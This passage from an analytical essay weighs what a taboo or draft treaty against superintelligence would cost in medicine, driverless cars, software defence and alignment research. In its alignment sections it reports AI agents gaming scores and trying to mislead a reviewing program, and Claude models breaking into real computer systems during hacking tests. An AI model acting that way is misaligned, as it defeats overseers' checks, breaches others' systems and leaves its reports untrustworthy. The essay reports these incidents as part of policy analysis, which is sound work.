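If the first warning lowered support for building superintelligence but not use of the skin program, its effect would be narrow. If use also fell, the researchers should ask participants whether they think the program is likely to contribute to superintelligence or depends on a company that builds dangerous models. People who say no to both and still avoid the program would be the clearest cases of overbroad stigma. The program would also need to improve doctors' accuracy, since refusing a useless program harms nobody.

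The experiment would have to be large. If 70% of people chose the AI program after the neutral text, the researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group, or nearly 27,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%. Detecting a fall to 65% would take about 1,400 in each group, fewer people in total than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Even a three-point fall could affect a great many patients in a country that carries out tens of millions of mammograms a year.

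Reading one text on one afternoon is also very different from hearing warnings for years. The researchers should send some participants a new warning each week for a month, then contact everyone again to see whether the effect fades or accumulates. Even this would leave out the influence of friends, employers and politicians, who can turn a private worry into a hospital ban on AI. A campaign group planning advertisements about extinction could help by randomly choosing which towns see them first. Clinics in all the towns could then count how many patients ask for a doctor to read their scans without AI.

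## Which useful AI a taboo could catch, and the cost

A taboo could catch useful AI through public aversion or through broad rules. Aversion could lead people to refuse useful AI even when no rule requires them to, and it mainly threatens products they can see. For example, a patient might ask for a doctor to read her scan without AI, although most campaigners against superintelligence want her to have that program. Governments could also make rules broad on purpose because narrow ones are hard to enforce. These rules would mainly threaten new general-purpose models and the research behind them, which few people ever see.

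### Rules drawn wide on purpose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works, published a draft treaty in November 2025 to show how governments could carry out the prohibition proposed in the Statement on Superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computation developers use to train AI. They measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs.

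| Training computation | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition's technical body makes an exception |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lowest limit and two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Renting them for those two years at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $560,000, so the ban would affect universities and small companies as well as OpenAI. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about three times the permitted amount of computation to train. People could keep using existing models, and MIRI's *Summary* says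 the limits exclude most household and personal use.

The draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI and on better AI chips. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, publishing or teaching the prohibited part of this research. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would stay legal unless it made AI more capable in general.

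Because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training, Scher and colleagues limit computation, and set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. They accept that the world would give up some useful AI, possibly for decades. The rules are therefore overbroad, but not because of stigma. They think inspectors could not pick out the dangerous models above 10²⁴ FLOP in time, not that every model above that level is dangerous.

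### Medicine and self-driving cars

These rules would not affect most medical AI. Training a program to read mammograms takes far less than 10²² FLOP, the lowest limit. A hospital could also adapt an existing general-purpose model by training it further on medical text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each word or piece of a word, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on a billion of these pieces would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the lowest limit.

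Some biological research needs much more computing power. ESM3, a model that scientists used in 2024 to design a new fluorescent protein, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, just over the limit. The draft lists medical technology among the activities that could get an exception, but either the United States or China could veto it, so a laboratory might wait for reasons unrelated to its model. Permission can be slow even when governments aren't quarrelling, as PhilRice found with Golden Rice. Doctors who use general-purpose models to write up appointments would lose only future improvements, and the harm to patients depends on how good those would have been.

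Self-driving cars depend even less on the largest models. The driving software has to react in a fraction of a second on a computer inside the car, which limits how large the software can be. Developers do use general-purpose AI, and in 2024 researchers at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, built an experimental driving system on Google's Gemini model. But the draft lists self-driving vehicles as another possible exception, and developers could still build on existing models.

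Public aversion is a bigger threat to driverless cars than a treaty. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Such crashes are rare enough to make the figure uncertain, and Waymo was studying its own product, but people who refuse the cars may well be giving up some safety. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, the share of American drivers who said they were afraid of self-driving cars rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in early 2023. The rise came before the open letter and the statement on extinction risk, so those warnings cannot explain it.

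An accident in October 2023 could have spread the fear from one company to another. A human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and the robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and had provided more than ten million paid rides by mid-2025. Regulators and passengers evidently distinguished Waymo from a competitor that had hidden something.

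### Software defence

People who repair software flaws depend heavily on the newest models, because an attacker's newer model may find flaws that an older one misses. A treaty would deny better models to both defenders and attackers. If nobody's abilities improved, defenders could work through the flaws that today's models can find without a new model revealing thousands more. But a government might break the treaty by secretly training a stronger model, which it could use to attack systems whose defenders had only old ones.

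Aversion to AI would hold back defenders more than attackers. A hospital board might turn down an AI security program because patients dislike AI, but a criminal gang has no reason to care what patients think. There is little sign of this so far, perhaps because hardly any patients know which program checks the hospital's software.

### Alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, and some now rely on capable models to do the work. Losing this research could increase the danger that a taboo on superintelligence is meant to reduce.

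In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in other models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they worked on were small, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents surveyed earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip. They shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

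The agents reduced all ten faults, and their top-scoring methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety research supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because their best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a laboratory could afford many more attempts by agents.

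Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, the agents tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals.

A smaller trial came closer to the problem AI companies face, which is making a new model safe when it is more capable than the old ones. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and brought its alignment score to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Anthropic had an interest in these results, since it makes the models and two of the three researchers were its employees or fellows. More importantly, researchers already knew how to measure every fault in the study. If a model hid a dangerous aim well enough to pass the tests, the agents would have no score to improve.

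Scher and colleagues had already considered whether AI could do alignment research fast enough to make a long halt unnecessary. They call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble" because early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust. Chen and colleagues' results concern the easier problems, so they don't refute this argument.

The draft's limits on computation would not have stopped the main experiment directly. Thirty minutes on one of those chips is at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so all 1,601 attempts together would have used less than 10²² FLOP. But Opus 4.8 almost certainly took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the agents would not have existed if the treaty had taken effect in November 2025.

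If a treaty took effect now, Opus 4.8 would already exist, but researchers might not be able to use it freely. The draft treaty does not restrict existing models, partly because those of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train it. An agent that invents training methods is a step in that direction. If governments wait longer, they will have better safety tools, but the case for restricting those tools will also be stronger.

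### When Anthropic stopped its tests

A halt can stop safety work even when nobody intends it to. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside company had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also stopped some of the riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already paused some work on its models over safety concerns.

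The halt was a precaution, not stigma. Anthropic knew what had gone wrong, stopped the tests that could repeat it, and resumed them after adding safeguards. One safeguard was a program that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the model can carry it out. Outside testers also had to agree to check that their test environments were sealed. Stigma would have looked more like ending the tests permanently or stopping unrelated ones.

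The pause still kept outside experts from measuring how well unreleased models could attack computers, and Anthropic did not say how long it lasted. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. It has since added new checks, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules. A longer halt would have delayed these improvements too.

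Pauses can also make time for safety work. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that rewarded cheating.

### Lives lost and extinction risk

Suppose that an AI program saves 10,000 lives a year and that a taboo cuts its use by 20% for five years. The program then saves 10,000 × 0.2 × 5 = 10,000 fewer lives. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the taboo would prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the risk of extinction by 10,000 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1.25 in a million. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction, that reduction is only 1/80,000 of the risk.

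The required reduction in risk grows with the losses. If a taboo caused a ten-year delay in medical advances that would have saved a million lives a year, it would have to lower the risk by one in 800. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an AI that transforms the whole economy. It calculates that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept an immediate, one-off risk of extinction to get such an AI only if the risk was below 0.28%. By the same reasoning, a taboo that prevented all the benefits would have to remove at least that much risk, more than 2,000 times as much as in the first example.

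A taboo could do more harm than good if it stops safety research. Suppose that without a taboo there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence, and a 10% chance that it then kills everyone, for a total risk of 5%. A taboo lowers the chance that anyone builds it to 40%. If safety research continues as before, the total risk falls to 4%. But if the loss of research raises the danger of a superintelligence from 10% to 12.5%, the total is 5% again. At 13%, the total is 5.2%. That increase of 0.2 percentage points means an expected 16 million additional deaths, far more than the 10,000 lives in the first sum.

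The timing of a taboo also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses during a rapid rise in AI's abilities. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard (the total danger over time) by 0.117. On the usual definition of hazard, that would raise a 50% chance of survival to about 56%. If developers move their research computing power to safety work during the pause, the reduction is 0.255, which would raise the chance from 50% to about 65%. Later pauses help less, and after about 16 months a pause does harm, because people are already exposed to a dangerous model while they wait. Moving computing power to safety work delays the point at which pauses become harmful by less than a month. These figures come from one invented scenario, but they suggest that a taboo could be useful early and harmful late.

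Delay also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that each extra year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about 1%, while dangers that accumulate with time, such as asteroid strikes, add only 0.003% a year. On those numbers, delay is clearly worthwhile. But if other new technologies are at least as dangerous as AI, getting superintelligence sooner might reduce the total risk.

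Critics object to using numbers like these in a calculation at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against and no accepted theory to derive them from. The required change of 1.25 in a million is very small, but that is not evidence that a taboo would achieve it, and no survey or experiment could detect a change of that size.

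A related objection is that the risk of a large enough disaster can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. A mugger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save an astronomical number of people. If you judge by the expected number of lives saved, you should hand over the wallet even if the chance that he is telling the truth is tiny. Yudkowsky does not think his own case for a ban is like this, because he considers extinction likely. But an AI company could also use the sum above to defend any product, by claiming that it lowers the risk of extinction by two in a million.

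### Exemptions

Governments could reduce the losses without knowing the exact risk by approving whole categories in advance, so that a cancer laboratory would not need a separate decision for each model. The draft allows this for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP but lets the technical body decide whether to do it.

They could also raise the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals to start regulating models at limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Only the highest would exempt ESM3. A higher limit exempts more of the useful models, but if training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below it sooner.

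Regular reviews would help correct limits that are too strict or too loose. MIRI's draft calls for a conference every three years, while another proposal calls for a review of its limit at least once a year. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change a limit for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk, but there is no equally quick way to loosen a limit that is holding up a useful medical model. A treaty could also require safety tests to resume as soon as the test environment is secure, even if training stays frozen. None of these measures would help with public aversion, because people can refuse a product even if every government allows it.

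Some supporters of a ban worry that exemptions would weaken it by inviting people to weigh costs and benefits case by case. It can also be hard to tell which work deserves an exemption. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that separating harmless AI work from dangerous work is one of the main difficulties in verifying a treaty.

The ban on commercial whaling, which took effect in the 1980s, shows how an exemption can go wrong. The whaling treaty still let countries kill whales for scientific research. Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales under one research programme and sold the meat, until the International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the programme did not qualify as science. Most countries observed the ban, but the exemption let the country that most wanted to hunt whales continue.

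An exemption for self-driving cars would be fairly hard to abuse, since inspectors can check whether a model does anything besides drive. Companies could easily abuse an exemption for training powerful models in the name of safety, because the leading ones already cite safety as one of their reasons for building AI. Governments could instead exempt tests and alignment research on existing models. Researchers would lose the chance to learn from stronger ones, but the trial in which Sonnet 5 improved a more capable model is some evidence that they could still make progress.
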